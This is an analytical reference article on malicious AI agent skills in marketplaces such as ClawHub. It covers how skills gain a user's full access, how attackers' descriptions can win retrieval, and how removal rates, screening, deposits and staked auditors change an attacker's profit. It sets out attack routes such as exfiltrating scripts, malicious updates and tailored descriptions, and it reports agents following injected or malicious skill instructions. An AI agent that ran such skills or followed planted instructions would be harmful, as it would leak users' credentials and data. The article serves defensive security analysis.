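# Malicious third-party skills for AI agents: the attacker's payoff and the cost of detection

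## What agent skills are and how agents come to install them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out over many steps, running code and calling outside services with little human supervision. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, such as extracting tables from a PDF. Anyone can write a skill, and authors publish them on marketplaces, which are public registries where other people find and install them. Some users now leave the searching and installing to their agents.

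A malicious skill is one whose publisher intends it to harm whoever installs it, but skills can also do harm that nobody intended. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project whose marketplace supplies much of the evidence in this field, gave an example of each in a June 2026 post. The first skill is supposed to summarise log files, but a bundled script sends them off the user's machine. The second is well-meant but directs the agent to a command that wipes a live system if given the wrong option. Only the publisher of the first skill expects a return. Whether that return is worth the effort depends on how much access an installed skill has, how soon somebody detects it, and how many users or agents install it before then.

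### The format

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 and released the specification as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now oversees the standard and that several dozen agent products have adopted it, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. An author can therefore write one skill and reach the users of many companies' agents.

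*What are skills*, the Agent Skills standard's own introduction, defines a skill as a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md and may also include folders for scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. SKILL.md starts with a short header that names the skill and describes its purpose, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Anthropic explains the format with its own PDF skill, which lets its model Claude fill out forms. Li and colleagues give a similar example called pdf-processing. Its instructions tell the agent to run a bundled script, extract.py, on the user's file, to read PDFs from the current folder and write the results to an output folder, and to call another script, merge.py, if the user wants to join several files.

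*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as having four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, which determines whether the skill suits the agent's current situation and goal. π is the policy, which chooses the agent's next action based on what it has seen so far. T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface (name, parameters, return values) through which the agent or another skill calls it. The paper distinguishes a skill from a tool, which performs one operation through a fixed interface, and from a prompt template, which is text with no conditions attached. In a SKILL.md package, the description roughly corresponds to C, and the instructions and scripts together make up π. An attacker cares most about π, because whoever publishes the skill writes the sequence of actions that someone else's agent will perform.

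### The marketplaces

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that Peter Steinberger launched in 2025 as Clawdbot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, he renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic objected to the name, and then OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can use the files, command line and web browser of the machine it runs on. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has more than 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Publishers upload skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and users download them from there. The web-hosting company Vercel runs skills.sh, a directory and leaderboard for skills that work with many different agents. Its installer fetches skills from GitHub or other sources.

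ClawHub's size changes quickly, so any figure for it needs a date. In February 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported on an audit of 2,857 skills. By 1 June, OpenClaw had scan results for the latest public versions of 67,453 skills. *After the Party* (2026), which compares three snapshots of the registry, found that the number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days and that most of those visible in June dated from only two months. Doubling doesn't explain the gap between 2,857 and 67,453, so either the registry grew much faster at the start or the February audit covered only part of it.

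Numbers for skills.sh are less reliable. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, listed about 610,000 on the site's leaderboard in June 2026 but didn't make clear whether that meant skills or installs. The wider pool of skills is larger than any of these figures. Hugging Face's *skills 2m* dataset held about two million skill records with GitHub addresses in July 2026, though some look like copies that one collection took from another.

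Security writers consider agent skills and the way they are installed part of the software supply chain, which is everything a program depends on that its operators don't control: third-party code, the registries that distribute it, the tools that build it, and the accounts that control each of these. An attacker who compromises one link reaches everyone downstream without attacking them individually. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) therefore tells users to treat a skill as a software dependency. It warns especially about skills that fetch outside content, because that content can contain instructions and can change after the user has decided to trust the skill.

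### One skill from publication to execution

To share the PDF skill on ClawHub, its author needs a GitHub account that meets a minimum age, which was one week in February 2026. The author then uploads the folder with a single command. ClawHub creates a version record that nobody can alter, so correcting the skill means publishing a new version.

Li and colleagues write that the major marketplaces impose no mandatory security review. That matches what The Hacker News found at ClawHub in February, when the only restriction was the age of the account, but ClawHub has since added checks. OpenClaw's June post describes a check before publication in which three scanners examine each new version. OpenClaw's own static analysis looks for dangerous patterns in the code, VirusTotal looks for known malware, and Nvidia's SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions and for mismatches between purpose and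 behaviour. A language-model reviewer called ClawScan weighs the results and gives a verdict. By November 2026 the scanners had changed, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes an audit page that combines SkillSpector, A.I.G from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, and ClawScan's own risk analysis. The audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, requested access and contents fit together, so a PDF skill that reads PDFs should pass. *Security Audits* also warns that a pass does not guarantee safety, and it lists a "Pending" status for releases whose audit has not finished.

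The listing requirements are looser on skills.sh, which indexes every public skill distributed through its installer. Partner companies routinely audit these skills, but the directory removes a skill only if it fails every partner's audit.

Next, somebody has to find the skill. A ClawHub listing shows a summary, the version history, the audit result, and counts of downloads, installs and stars. skills.sh ranks skills by installs, which its installer reports anonymously for users who opt in, and it removes duplicates every hour to make the counts harder to inflate. A searcher can see from these counts how popular a skill is, but not whether any earlier users read it, and Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can inflate them. In *After the Party*, the top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads, so a new PDF skill competes with all the other skills for the rest.

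Installation takes one more command. OpenClaw copies the folder into the user's workspace and records where it came from, so that later updates come from the same listing. Checking the skill is now up to the user. *Authoring Agent Skills* recommends reading the SKILL.md file, scripts, reference material and any web addresses, and comparing each with the skill's stated purpose. The advice is sound, but the skill works even if the user ignores it. Li and colleagues add that this one approval covers every action the skill later directs, in all future sessions, and still applies when the contents change, because the user trusts the skill rather than a particular version of it. ClawHub's unalterable records reduce this last risk, since the installed version stays the same until the user or the agent updates it.

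The agent then loads the skill in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. When the agent starts up, it puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the model's context, the text it works from. According to Anthropic's documentation, this takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request arrives, the model decides whether the description fits it. Li and colleagues write this decision as a function r(q, mᵢ), which returns 1 if the name and description mᵢ of skill i are relevant to the user's request q, and 0 if they are not. If the result is 1, the agent reads the full instructions, normally under 5,000 tokens, and opens the remaining files only as the instructions call for them. At this stage the model checks for relevance, and it relies on text that the skill's author wrote.

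Finally, the agent runs extract.py. The script's code never enters the model's context; only its printed output does. If extract.py did something besides extracting text, the model couldn't detect it. Any check at this point has to come from the software that hosts the agent, and protections vary by host. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, when a developer uses it through Anthropic's programming interface, but with the user's full local access under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code offers file and network isolation, but the user has to turn it on.

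### Access without a break-in

A program has ambient authority when it gets access from the session it runs in, without having to request it. A text editor can open any file that the user who started it can open, and a skill's script inherits the user's access in the same way.

Li and colleagues express the consequence in set notation. Let A be all the actions available to the agent, such as file operations, network calls, and starting other programs. Let Dᵢ be the actions listed in skill i's description and optional header fields. The specification does not require the author to make Dᵢ complete, nor does it require the host software to restrict the skill to Dᵢ. The user reads only Dᵢ but grants the skill all of A, so each installed skill can also use the actions it doesn't list, A \ Dᵢ. For the PDF skill, Dᵢ is handling PDFs with two scripts. On an ordinary laptop without a sandbox, A includes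 running commands and reading saved passwords and the keys that log the user in to other machines and paid services.

An author can use one of those header fields, allowed-tools, to name the tools the skill needs. Claude Code applies the field, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. A user therefore cannot rely on the declaration without knowing which software will run the skill.

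Ambient authority makes possible the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program is tricked into using its own access for someone else. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler that had permission to write to the directory that held a computer's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, which overwrote the records. An agent with a skill loaded is in much the same position, because its user gave it access for the user's purposes but the skill's author supplies the instructions. Li and colleagues point out that these instructions are not marked as untrusted and have the same authority as the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing orders to the model.

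The comparison fits a skill's instructions better than its scripts. A malicious script may need no further deception after installation, because when the agent runs it, the operating system executes the code with the user's permissions. Either way, the attacker needs no software flaw or stolen password. Paul McCarty, who found 386 malicious skills on ClawHub in early February 2026, wrote that the attack needed "no technical exploits", Infosecurity Magazine reported.

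Earlier add-ons for language models gave their makers much less access. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, ran on the plugin maker's own servers, could make only the calls listed in their manifest, and were reviewed by OpenAI before publication. Li and colleagues say that plugins were also hard to write and that few developers or users adopted them. Skills require no programming, which helps explain why the marketplaces filled so quickly and why adding a malicious skill takes so little effort.

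### Who does the choosing

An attacker needs a person or a program to select the malicious skill. In the simplest case, a user browses a marketplace, reads a listing and types the install command. To succeed this way, the attacker has to persuade the user with a plausible name, a professional-looking description and a respectable download count.

An agent can also find and choose skills itself. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a skill library in which the agent reads the project's configuration files to identify the type of project, installs a matching bundle of skills, and then searches the bundle using a description of the task. A standard text-matching formula, BM25, ranks the results, and the agent loads the highest-scoring relevant skills into its context. The paper calls this process "invisible to the end user". *Skill-Composer* (2026) searches several marketplaces at once. It breaks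 the user's request into separate requirements, discards skills whose capabilities overlap, and assembles a set that covers as many of the requirements as it can. The paper presents moving this decision from the developer to the agent as an advantage. It is convenient, but it also means that an attacker's skill description has to match a query and doesn't have to convince a person. Both are research systems, and they do not show how often agents in everyday use install skills without asking.

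In the remaining route, another skill or agent recommends the skill. *SkillsVote* (2026) includes the instructions for an agent that only picks skills for a second agent, which does the work. Under these instructions, the first agent must read each candidate's SKILL.md rather than go by the name alone, and write guidance for the second agent on how to combine the selected skills.

A skill called find-skills brings the same arrangement to the public marketplaces. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces its full text and used it as the main target of an experiment on copying skills. When a user asks for help with a task, find-skills has the agent search skills.sh, present suitable skills, and install one with a command. The user may still make the final choice, but only from a shortlist that the agent drew up. To judge quality, the agent's instructions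 are to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs. Each installation that follows can add to the install count that skills.sh uses to rank its listings, so a malicious skill that reaches 1,000 installs by any means gains from each later recommendation.

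## Theory: the attacker's payoff from one malicious skill

An attacker spends resources to publish a malicious skill, gains access each time somebody installs it, and may suffer a further loss when the marketplace removes it. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a formula for this payoff. Its terms are sensible, but taken literally it can give a negative payoff for an attack that succeeded, and it subtracts amounts that have no common unit. Rewriting the payoff in money fixes both problems and makes it possible to compare the effects of faster removal, stricter screening and larger deposits.

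### Privilege, payoff and supply-chain risk

The formula starts from privilege, meaning the credentials that someone can reach and the actions that they can have executed. Jamshidi and colleagues turn these into one number:

Priv = α|C| + β log(|A| + 1)

C is the set of reachable credentials, such as session cookies, access tokens and the keys to paid services. A is the set of executable actions, such as running a command, writing a file or installing another skill. The vertical bars denote the size of a set, and α and β are weights that the analyst chooses. Because of the logarithm, each additional action counts for less than the one before, so an agent with a long list of tools doesn't get an inflated score. The added 1 makes privilege zero when there are no credentials and no actions.

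The payoff from a malicious skill, which the paper calls k*, is the change in privilege that comes with installation, less a term for detection:

U(k*) = Priv(after installation) − Priv(before installation) − DetectionCost(k*)

Supply-chain risk multiplies the expected payoff by the adoption probability, the chance that a given agent or user installs the skill:

SCR = E[U(k*)] · P(installation)

In an example with α and β equal to 1 and natural logarithms, the attacker starts with no access to a laptop. Once the owner installs the skill, the attacker can reach six credentials and execute 19 actions, so privilege rises from 0 to 6 + ln 20, or about 9.0. If the detection cost is 3, U is about 6.0. With an adoption probability of 0.1, SCR is about 0.6.

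With the same numbers, if the software that hosts the agent contained the skill by keeping all six credentials away from it, the attacker's gain would fall to ln 20, about 3.0, which is only enough to break even.

Counting doesn't capture how much each item is worth to the attacker. The key to a weather service and the password to a bank account each add 1. Permission to run any command on the machine counts as one action and adds ln 2, about 0.7, although it lets the attacker do nearly everything else on the list. Nineteen read-only actions add 3.0. Jamshidi and colleagues justify the logarithm by saying that the first high-impact action matters most and later low-impact ones matter little, but |A| counts all actions equally.

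### What the experiments measured

None of the paper's experiments estimates U. The paper reports SCR values of 0.035, 0.071 and 0.106 for low, medium and high installation probability. It gives no numbers for those probabilities, the weights, DetectionCost or the payoff itself, so readers can't calculate the payoff from the SCR values. If "low" meant a probability of 0.1, the payoff would be 0.35, but if it meant 0.01, the payoff would be 3.5.

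Jamshidi and colleagues present the steady rise across the three values as a sensitivity analysis. The values are in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3, which is what doubling and tripling P produces for any fixed payoff, even if the marketplace contains no malicious skills. The evaluation procedure includes a step that inspects each skill and runs it in a sandbox, but the paper reports no results for individual skills, and its limitations section describes the supply-chain estimate as made "probabilistically rather than empirically".

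The closest measurement is of how an agent's privileges change under prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in the agent's input makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Average privilege drift, the paper's measure of unintended gains in access, was 0.03 in ordinary runs, 0.21 under attack, and 0.09 under attack with defences on. This is evidence that hostile text can widen what an agent does with its access. It is weak evidence about the payoff from a skill, because the agent loads a skill's instructions as legitimate and the skill's scripts may not involve the model at all.

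The paper's headline result is how often an attack succeeds against several agents acting together, not what a malicious skill earns its publisher. The attack succeeded against one agent in 24% of 800 trials. Against a group of seven, it succeeded in 86% when the system carried out an action as soon as any one agent proposed it, close to the 85% expected from seven independent chances (1 − (1 − 0.24)⁷). When at least half the agents had to agree, it succeeded against seven in 48% of trials, which is hard to reconcile with the 24% for one agent. Seven agents that each fail 24% of the time produce 1.68 failures per trial on average, but four or more failures in 48% of trials would require an average of at least 1.92. Both figures can hold only if the agents were more vulnerable in the group runs than alone.

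### Where the formula fails

The worked example treated privilege as the attacker's, but Jamshidi and colleagues define it for a state of the system, meaning the machine and the agent running on it. Before the skill was installed, the agent could already reach six credentials and perform 19 actions, and the skill works by using this ambient authority. Under their definition, installation therefore adds no credentials. It may add one action, worth ln 21 − ln 20, or 0.05. Ignoring that, the gain is zero and U is −3.

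Wider adoption then lowers the risk score when it should raise it. With U at −3, SCR is −0.3 when one agent in ten installs the skill and −1.5 when half of them do, so the most widely installed malicious skill on the marketplace would have the lowest score. Reading Priv as the attacker's own privilege avoids this, because the attacker starts with no access to the laptop and ends with six credentials and 19 actions.

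DetectionCost has a similar problem, because it subtracts the defender's spending from the attacker's payoff. The paper defines the term as "defensive detection and containment overhead", but the payoff should fall by what the attacker loses when a skill is detected, such as an account or a week's work. Suppose two skills each bring a privilege gain of 9.0. A simple scan catches the first, so DetectionCost is 0.5 and U is 8.5. The second takes a long investigation to uncover, so DetectionCost is 8 and U is 1.0. The formula therefore rates the skill that is harder to detect as less profitable. The term would not fit a measure of total harm either, because the defender's spending should then be added to the total.

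Even with both terms assigned to the attacker, the formula subtracts a cost in money, effort or lost accounts from a weighted count of credentials and actions. The weights could convert that count into the same units as the cost, for example if α were in dollars per credential. But Jamshidi and colleagues set the weights by relative importance, which ranks credentials against actions without putting either in the same units as the cost.

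Finally, SCR multiplies all of U by the probability of installation, so it counts the detection cost once per expected install. In practice, a marketplace removes a listing once, however many people installed it. The formula also leaves out time, so a skill that stays up for a month can have the same U as one that disappears within an hour. A single probability also does not show how many agents are exposed.

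### The payoff in money

The following model is this reference's own illustration. It prices one listing in dollars:

profit = (λ/δ) · q · v − c − L

Here λ is the number of installs a day while the skill is on the marketplace, and δ, the daily removal rate, is the chance that the marketplace takes it down on any given day. The average time from publication to removal is 1/δ days, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. The expected number of installs is therefore λ/δ. Only a share q of these installs yields anything the attacker can use or sell, and each of those is worth v. The attacker pays c to publish and loses L when the skill is removed, for instance because an account needs replacing or the marketplace keeps a deposit.

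With 10 installs a day and a removal rate of 0.1 per day, the skill stays up for 10 days and collects 100 installs. If q is 0.2, 20 of those installs yield something. At $5 each, the attacker takes in $100 and keeps $79 after subtracting $1 for publishing and $20 lost on removal.

The $5 price comes from *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023), which collected listings between April 2019 and May 2022 from Genesis Market, a criminal marketplace that sold access to infected computers. The median asking price was $5, and 91% of prices fell between $1 and $20. The attacker in the example loses $1 at a price of $1 and makes $379 at a price of $20, so the price of access alone can determine whether the skill is profitable.

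These prices may be too low for a malicious skill. Criminals charged each other these amounts for an ordinary victim's passwords and logged-in browser sessions, before the same machines also held agents' keys to paid services. Nurmi and colleagues also found that logins to individual online accounts had a median price of $7 on a second marketplace, so an attacker can earn more by selling one victim's accounts separately. The other inputs are assumptions. Measured live times vary, and an attacker who rents ready-made malware spends more than $1 up front.

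Of the terms in the earlier formula, privilege gain affects q and v, adoption determines λ, and detection acts through δ and L. The defender's spending doesn't appear in the attacker's payoff, because scanning hurts the attacker only if it leads to faster removal, more rejections or a larger loss.

Doubling the removal rate to 0.2 a day halves the live time and the takings, leaving a profit of $29. Halving q has the same effect, so a sandbox that protects half the victims reduces the attacker's profit as much as removing the skill twice as fast. The attacker breaks even at a removal rate of about 0.48 a day, or an average live time of 2.1 days. If the marketplace instead leaves the removal rate at 0.1 and raises the penalty, it has to raise the loss to $99 for the attacker to break even.

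These figures are averages over many listings. A single listing that earns $10 a day takes 2.1 days to recover its $21 cost. At a removal rate of 0.1 per day, about 19% of listings are removed before then and lose money. The attacker can lose at most $21 on a listing, while an unusually long-lived one may earn several hundred dollars, so someone who publishes many skills can ignore the failures.

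The model simplifies two things that probably matter. It stops counting at removal, but taking down a listing doesn't by itself delete the copies users have installed. If a copy keeps collecting new credentials, v is higher than the proceeds of a single sale.

The model also assumes that λ and δ are unrelated, although a popular skill has more users who might notice something wrong. Suppose the removal rate were 0.05 plus 0.005 for each daily install. At ten installs a day, the rate would still be 0.1 and the profit $79. At a hundred a day, the rate would be 0.55 and the profit about $161, compared with $979 if the rate stayed at 0.1. Ten times as many installs would therefore only roughly double the attacker's profit.

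### Screening and the price of another attempt

Marketplaces can also block a malicious skill before anyone installs it. If a screen rejects 90% of malicious submissions and each attempt costs the attacker only the $1 for publishing, getting one skill listed takes ten attempts on average. This raises the cost of publishing from $1 to $10 and lowers the attacker's profit from $79 to $70.

If the attacker forfeits the $20 on every attempt, whether the screen rejects the skill or the marketplace removes it later, ten attempts cost $200 in forfeits and $10 in publishing. The attacker takes in $100 and so loses $110.

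| Case | Takings | Publishing | Forfeits and losses | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen, removal rate 0.1 | $100 | $1 | $20 | $79 |
| No screen, removal rate 0.2 | $50 | $1 | $20 | $29 |
| 90% screen, free retries | $100 | $10 | $20 | $70 |
| 90% screen, $20 forfeited per attempt | $100 | $10 | $200 | −$110 |

With the screen in place, a forfeit of $9 per attempt is enough to reduce the attacker's payoff to zero, whereas without it the attacker would have to lose $99 when the skill is removed. A screen reduces the payoff mainly by multiplying the effect of a penalty, so it has little effect when there is no penalty.

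The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If a scanner always returns the same verdict on the same files, the attacker has to change the skill between attempts, which takes work and raises c. If the attacker can also learn from rejections what the scanner detects, later attempts become easier.

### How other models treat detection

Game theorists had written down attackers' payoffs long before skills existed. MacQueen and Wright (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, studied an organisation that has many malware detectors to choose from but can afford to run only a few. It picks a set at random, according to probabilities that the attacker can observe, and the attacker then chooses which software vulnerability to exploit. With p as the chance of detection, the attacker's utility is

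(1 − p) · reward − γ · cost

The attacker always bears the cost but receives the reward only if the attack goes undetected. The weight γ converts units of cost into units of reward, a conversion that U lacks. The defender has a separate equation, which contains the damage from undetected attacks and the cost of running the detectors. MacQueen and Wright based that cost on how often the detectors flag harmless files. Defensive spending therefore affects the attacker's payoff only through p.

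Their equation gives the same result as the free-retry case when applied to one submission under the 90% screen. An accepted skill is worth $80 after the loss on removal, and one submission in ten is accepted, so each submission is worth $8 on average. Subtracting the $1 cost of publishing leaves $7 an attempt, or $70 over the ten attempts that one listing takes. The equation is less suited to what happens after publication, because a detected attack earns nothing in their game. If a marketplace removes a skill on the tenth day, the attacker keeps what it earned on the first nine.

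MacQueen and Wright argue for choosing detectors at random because an attacker can plan around a fixed set. In their scan results from 86 antivirus tools on more than 30,000 malware samples, no tool detected more than 84% of the vulnerabilities that the samples exploited. In their tests, an optimised random choice of tools did better than always running the tools with the best record. A marketplace that can't run every scanner on every submission also has to choose between a fixed set and a random one. But the study's rewards and costs are scores derived from a public database of vulnerabilities, so the results compare defences and don't measure what any attacker earned.

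Yang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Attack-Defense Quantification Based On Game-Theory*, define an attacker's utility as benefit minus cost. They divide cost into resources, such as computing power, and the attacker's risk of exposure, then drop resources because they consider exposure the main influence on attackers' decisions. They therefore count detection as a cost to the attacker, whereas Jamshidi and colleagues count the defender's overhead. Under their test of deterrence, a network is safe when even the attacker's best strategy costs more than it brings in.

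Two of their assumptions fit skills poorly. In their formula, exposure falls as an attack takes longer, which may suit a slow intrusion into one network, but each day a skill stays publicly listed gives the marketplace another chance to remove it. They also treat the game as zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. A stolen session that sells for $5 can cost its owner far more, so a defender who estimated the attacker's motive from the victim's losses would overstate it.

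These calculations all rank attacks by their average return, but attackers who dislike uncertainty may choose differently. In *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem*, Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis (2021) calculated how much their choices differ. They ran ransomware, a keylogger (a program that records what the victim types) and a cryptocurrency miner on an infected router, and measured how often three detectors caught each one. They calculated expected utility as (1 − p) · u(v), where u can be curved to represent a liking or dislike of risk.

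The detectors caught the ransomware more often than the keylogger, so the ransomware had to be worth more for an attacker to prefer it. It had to be worth 64 times as much for a risk-averse attacker and 16 times as much for a risk-seeking one. At the same detection rates, a risk-neutral attacker would switch to ransomware at about 23 times. The measurements came from 15 runs of each program on a small test network, and Galinkin and colleagues picked the two levels of risk preference as illustrations. The difference between 16 and 64 comes entirely from the attacker's attitude to risk. A removal rate that deters a risk-averse attacker may have no effect on a risk-seeking one, particularly when the most an attacker can lose on a listing is $21.

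### Deposits

ClawHub's minimum account age gives a publisher little to lose. A deposit would raise L directly. In the example without a screen, a publisher who stood to lose a $99 deposit on removal would have no reason to publish a malicious skill, if the marketplace could always collect the deposit. If attackers withdrew half of the deposits before anyone proved malice, the deposit would have to be $198.

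The advantage of a deposit over a fee of the same size is that honest publishers get it back. At 5% interest, tying up $99 for a year costs them about $5. Their larger worry is losing the deposit by mistake, because every detector has a false-positive rate, the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags.

A fixed deposit also fails against a skill that many people install. Each install gives the attacker a 20% chance of $5, so it is worth $1 on average. At 100 installs a day and a removal rate of 0.1 per day, the attacker expects to take $1,000, and a $99 deposit still leaves a profit of $900. To deter attackers at every size, the deposit would have to match the expected takings, (λ/δ) · q · v. An honest publisher whose skill attracts 1,000 installs a day would then have to lock up about $10,000, or $1,000 if malicious skills stayed live for an average of one day instead of ten. A marketplace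 that is slow to find malicious skills can compensate by requiring larger deposits, but its most popular honest publishers would have to lock up the most money.

### Staked auditors

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry, SIGIL, that requires the deposit from auditors instead, as staked tokens. Each publisher pays a fee in advance, which SIGIL uses to pay at least five auditors to examine the skill. Auditors with good records have more voting weight. An auditor who votes with the final verdict earns a reward, and one who votes against it loses twice the base reward. If an approved skill later proves malicious, the auditors who approved it lose part of their stake, which goes to the person who reported the skill, the auditors who objected and the registry's treasury.

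The publisher of that skill loses only the fee. Shen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that publishing a malicious skill is never profitable, based on a one-round game between a developer and an auditor. An honest auditor earns the reward, a dishonest one loses the stake, and a malicious developer loses the publication fee in every outcome. The developer always loses because the game assumes that an honest majority of auditors always reaches the correct verdict, so the developer's payoffs include no gain from a malicious skill that gets through. The game also assumes that any bribe is smaller than the auditor's penalty, although an attacker who expected to earn more than the penalty could offer a larger bribe.

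In their own test, six audit methods voted on 1,079 real skills and together missed 1.48% of the malicious ones. If each submission had that chance of getting through, the attacker in the money example would need about 68 attempts per listing. At $1 per attempt, the attacker would still make a $12 profit, which would fall to zero if each attempt cost about $1.18.

SIGIL's fee could plausibly reach that level. Shen and colleagues measured each method's language-model input and output as a share of a $20 monthly subscription. On that basis, five reviews would cost from $0.23 with the cheapest model-based method to $2.79 with the most expensive. So the fee may deter this attacker, because everyone pays it on every submission, including people who submit free PDF skills.

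The test is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Scanners helped select and label the skills, and some of the methods tested were also scanners. Nearly three quarters of the skills were malicious. The six methods had equal, fixed votes, whereas auditors in a working SIGIL would choose their own methods and carry different weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in labelling and say the result doesn't estimate how a deployed committee would perform.

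The six methods also wrongly rejected 4.52% of harmless skills. SIGIL doesn't take a deposit from publishers, but a marketplace that did could use this figure to estimate how much honest publishers would lose. With a $99 forfeit and the same rate of wrongful forfeits, an honest publisher would lose about $4.47 per skill on average. With the $9 forfeit that is enough to deter the attacker behind a 90% screen, the loss would be about 41 cents. Pairing a screen with a small forfeit therefore deters the same attacker at a much lower cost to honest publishers, if the screen's false-positive rate is no higher.

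Penalties on auditors can also be too high. Shen and colleagues simulated 600 rounds of auditing with different penalties. When the penalty was 1.5 times the base reward, auditors who were right only 65% of the time still made a profit. At four times the base reward, auditors who were right 80% of the time lost 64.71 tokens from a starting balance of 200. Harsh penalties thus drive out useful auditors who make occasional mistakes, and the submissions they would have reviewed have to wait for someone else. SIGIL already raises the reward by 25% for each interval in which too few auditors come forward.

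### Reputation without a lasting identity

Even without a deposit, an established publisher risks losing the good record that attracts users. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when this risk is enough to keep a seller honest. The paper mainly applies the model to AI agents that sell services under identities anyone can create, but it covers any market where reputation brings business and a seller can start again under a new name.

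Reputation in the model has two parts, an average score and the depth of the record behind it. Together they determine v, the value of the business that customers entrust to the seller in one period (a different quantity from the price of access above). An honest seller earns a fee f on each dollar of v. A seller who cheats takes a share θ of it, loses a stake worth a share κˢ, and pays a fixed cost κᴿ to re-enter the market:

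payoff from cheating = (θ − κˢ) · v − κᴿ

A better reputation raises v, which increases both the income from honesty and the amount a publisher can steal. The same record that makes a publisher look safe therefore makes cheating worthwhile. For skills, the equivalent is a trusted publisher sending a malicious update to existing users.

The prospect of losing income while rebuilding restrains that publisher. Suppose a skill earns its author $50 a month and a new identity would need six months to reach the same position. The author would lose at most $300 by cheating, while a malicious update that 1,000 users accept would bring in $1,000 at the earlier average of $1 each. If a new identity could build a credible record in a few weeks, the author would have even less to lose. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a seller who keeps the old identity and its long record, but with a worse score, from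 one who has to start over and loses both. Reputation deters more strongly in the second case, which requires a marketplace that can tie the misconduct to the identity behind it.

A stake can fill the gap, at a price. Gatta and colleagues calculate the stake below which cheating can beat honesty on immediate income alone. For a seller at the top of the reputation scale, it is

κˢ = (θ − f − κᴿ/v) / (1 − a)

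where a is what the seller gives up per dollar staked, for example by not investing it elsewhere. Take a seller who handles $1,000, could steal half of it, earns a 10% fee, would pay $20 to re-enter, and gives up 5 cents per staked dollar. The threshold is 0.4, or a stake of $400. At that level, cheating brings in $80. Honest work brings in a $100 fee less $20 for the tied-up stake, also $80, before the cost of providing the service. Discouraging the dishonest seller has taken a fifth of the honest seller's fee.

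The calculation leaves out the future value of a good reputation, which normally encourages honesty, so the stake needed in practice may be smaller. It also assumes that the marketplace always catches the cheat and takes the stake. If the marketplace succeeds only half the time, a given stake deters half as much but ties up just as much of an honest seller's money.

Free skills are the hardest case. Gatta and colleagues require staking to cost less than the seller's fee, since otherwise an honest seller would do better to leave. An author who gives a skill away earns no fee, so any stake with a cost is a loss, and the author has no future income to lose from a bad reputation.

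## Models and simulations: from adoption to risk across many agents

The expected number of installs is enough to estimate an attacker's profit from one skill, but not to estimate systemic risk, the risk of harm to many agents at once through something they share. The same expected number can mean a few unrelated victims at a time or a rare event that hits every agent together. A compromised agent may also compromise others that never installed the skill. A single installation probability, as in the formula of Jamshidi and colleagues, can't distinguish these cases.

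### Being found, chosen and kept

For an attacker to profit from a skill, a search has to return it, the user or agent has to choose it from the results, and it has to stay installed until the attacker has gained something. The adoption probability is the product of these steps, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(adoption) = P(found) · P(chosen | found) · P(kept | chosen)

Suppose a malicious PDF skill appears in the search results of 20% of agents with a PDF task. If 30% of those agents choose it and half of them keep it long enough, the adoption probability is 3%. Doubling any one factor doubles this probability, but an attacker would have to raise each factor in a different way.

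*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) separates retrieval, which reduces a large pool of skills to a shortlist, from selection, which decides what the agent will use. Successful retrieval doesn't guarantee successful selection. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents retrieved a relevant skill but still made poor decisions about loading and using it.

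How often a search finds a particular skill depends on how many other skills there are and how similar they are. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) ranked skills by how closely their descriptions matched a task, using a small model that compares texts by meaning. The right skill came first 97.7% of the time in a pool of five random skills and 84.1% of the time in a pool of 100. When the skills were similar, it came first 70.5% of the time in a pool of five and 60.2% in a pool of 20.

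So in the larger pool of similar skills, another skill ranked first in about two out of five searches, even though these competitors were ordinary skills not written to win the ranking. An attacker who tailors a description should do better. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a test on coding agents. When they rewrote only the descriptions of their malicious skills to suit one family of tasks, the agents reproduced the malicious code in up to 86.7% of tasks. With general descriptions and a broader set of tasks, the figure was 20.3% to 41.8%, depending on the model.

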